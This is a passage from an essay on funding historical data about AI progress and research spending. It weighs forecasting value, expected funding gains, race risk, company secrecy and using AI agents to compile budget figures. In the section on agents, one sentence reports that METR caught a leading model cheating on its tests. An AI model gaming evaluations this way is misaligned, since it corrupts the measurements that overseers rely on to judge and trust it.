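People could easily read a much better dataset and not change what they do. Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make. An official told that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether a new policy would make it 10%. AI has also passed professional exams and other apparent milestones, but no single one has changed policy much.

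Forecasters also have trouble learning from data. In an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, one group of superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. They still underestimated it in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

Muehlhauser was discouraged about strategy research in general. He wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that even after he had spent hundreds of hours in discussion with experienced people, they still disagreed about whether faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Several people, including him, had tried for years to clarify the big questions, and he wasn't sure they had made much progress.

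Yet the same essay's list of research he had found especially informative since 2015 includes OpenAI's *AI and Compute* and *AI and Efficiency*, which mostly measure past trends. They evidently didn't settle his strategic questions, but they did affect how he thought about them, which is perhaps as much as a data series can do.

The best reply to the objection draws on the complaint about the 20% forecast. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change if investment were higher or lower. Answering these questions requires knowing how progress has responded to investment in the past, so the neglected historical data would be most useful for the kind of forecast that officials are said to want.

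Some decisions depend heavily on how fast AI will change things. Grace told Filan that if a fast intelligence explosion is likely, people may have to prepare before it happens for anything they want afterward. If change will be slower, they can leave more for later.

The case for more funding depends on how likely the data is to change funders' decisions, which nobody has measured. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on AI risk, and a new dataset has a 5% chance of persuading it to move a tenth of that money to projects that do 50% more good. The expected gain is 5% × $10 million × 50%, or $250,000 in one year, which is roughly the cost of a researcher's time for a year. With a 1% chance, the gain is $50,000 and the project looks like a waste of money, unless the benefit lasts several years or other funders also respond. A funder could start by listing what it would do differently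 if the returns to research effort turned out to be 0.5, 1 or 2. If it would do the same thing in all three cases, the data isn't worth paying for.

### Would advocacy or safety research be a better use of the money?

Advocates and technical researchers can both argue that they work on the problem directly, while data only help other people do so. Data are more valuable when more people use them, so a movement with few people persuading governments may not need many more analysts.

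Grace (2022) disagrees and thinks the next person or dollar should go toward understanding the situation rather than intervening in it. She adds that careful research could be valuable even if AI turns out not to be very dangerous, because showing this would let many capable people work on something else. This is a good argument for research in general but a weaker one for collecting data, because figures on past budgets are unlikely to persuade anyone that AI is safe.

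The size of the field matters more here than either principle. In 2016, a $1 million dataset would have taken 15% of all spending by AI safety organisations. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a single grant worth more than three times the whole field's 2016 budget. The field is now large enough to fund a little more of this research without neglecting its other work.

A shortage of time may be a better reason to refuse funding. Sarma and colleagues think that building forecasting infrastructure nobody ends up needing would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it, but they also say that most of their proposals won't matter if advanced AI arrives within a few years. In that case, a history of AI spending that takes three years to compile would also come too late. Small projects that publish usable results within months are safer, although Muehlhauser's experience suggests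 that they persuade fewer people.

### Could the data speed up a race?

Forecasts can affect what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about transistors became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic AI forecasts to attract money and talent in the same way, and pessimistic ones to reduce investment or make people complacent.

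It is reasonable to worry that data about the frontier may advance AI. A chart of steadily rising capabilities helps a regulator, but it also helps a company raise money for a bigger training run. Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may advance AI, and says it chooses them because their main purpose is public understanding. Its clients have included OpenAI, xAI and the investment firm Sequoia.

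Historical data carry much less of this risk. Companies already know their own recent returns on research, and they seem very unlikely to raise their budgets because of what DARPA spent in 1974. An estimate showing very high returns to research effort could be an exception, because governments and investors would learn from it that more spending buys a lot of progress.

### What companies keep to themselves

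More funding for outside researchers won't get them the data most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues say the most informative evidence about AI's role in AI research is internal productivity figures, records of code changes and details of how research gets done, all of which companies own. They suggest a trusted consortium through which companies could share such data with regulators or independent evaluators. Setting this up would depend far more on agreements or laws than on research grants.

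Outsiders can sometimes work around the secrecy. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of large data centres and estimate their computing power and electricity use. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

The objection is weak for older data. Government archives hold much of the missing information about the 1960s to the 1990s, when public money paid for a large part of computing research. Historical data can also provide a baseline for anything companies later disclose. If a laboratory reported that its research output per dollar had doubled, the claim would be much easier to interpret next to several decades of earlier figures.

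### Can AI agents do the collecting?

If AI agents can now do this work cheaply, funders should mostly pay for computing and checking, and the old complaint about labour is much weaker. AI Impacts already spends some donations on contractors for what it calls "outsourceable data collection", so it found this part of its research the easiest to hand over even before agents could do it well.

General evidence about AI agents is encouraging but mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 does well on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but METR has caught another leading model cheating on its tests. That matters here because an invented budget figure does more harm than a missing one. Neither result measures how accurately agents read old documents.

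The RAND review is a closer example, because it summarises a large literature full of dates and percentages. Language models did most of the drafting, and people directed, checked and revised the text. The result is competent, but some inconsistencies remain. Sarma and colleagues give GPT-3's score on the same exam as about 44% in one chapter and about 43% in another. They also define "high-level machine intelligence", a central term in surveys of AI researchers, first as machines that outperform humans at every task and later as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

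Human authors make mistakes like these too, and one report is a tiny sample. A one-point difference is harmless, but an unnoticed change in definition is more worrying because it ruins a historical series.

If an agent found the document for each of the 600 budget figures and proposed a number, and a person took 20 minutes to check each one, the job would take 200 hours instead of 1,200. If 5% of the figures were still wrong, and the errors were small and random, they would hardly change the measured growth over sixty years. Inconsistent definitions would do more damage. If the agent counted the whole of DARPA's Strategic Computing Program as AI in the 1980s, but only the clearly relevant parts of other programmes in the 1990s, the data would show a boom and a crash that were partly imaginary. Checking each number against its source wouldn't reveal the problem, because every number would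 match its source.

AI agents may turn out to be most useful for applying one written definition of AI to tens of thousands of old grants, the task people have found most tedious. A person's judgement drifts over months of such work, but a team can rerun an agent on the whole collection in a few days whenever it changes the definition. The team could publish separate totals for a narrow and a broad meaning of AI, and have specialists label a random sample of grants by hand to estimate the error in each decade.

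Some of the work would remain slow, because agents can't read unscanned paper or recover the source code of a lost program. A funder could test the idea cheaply by paying to scan one agency's records from the 1970s, then having a historian and an agent independently extract the same few hundred figures.
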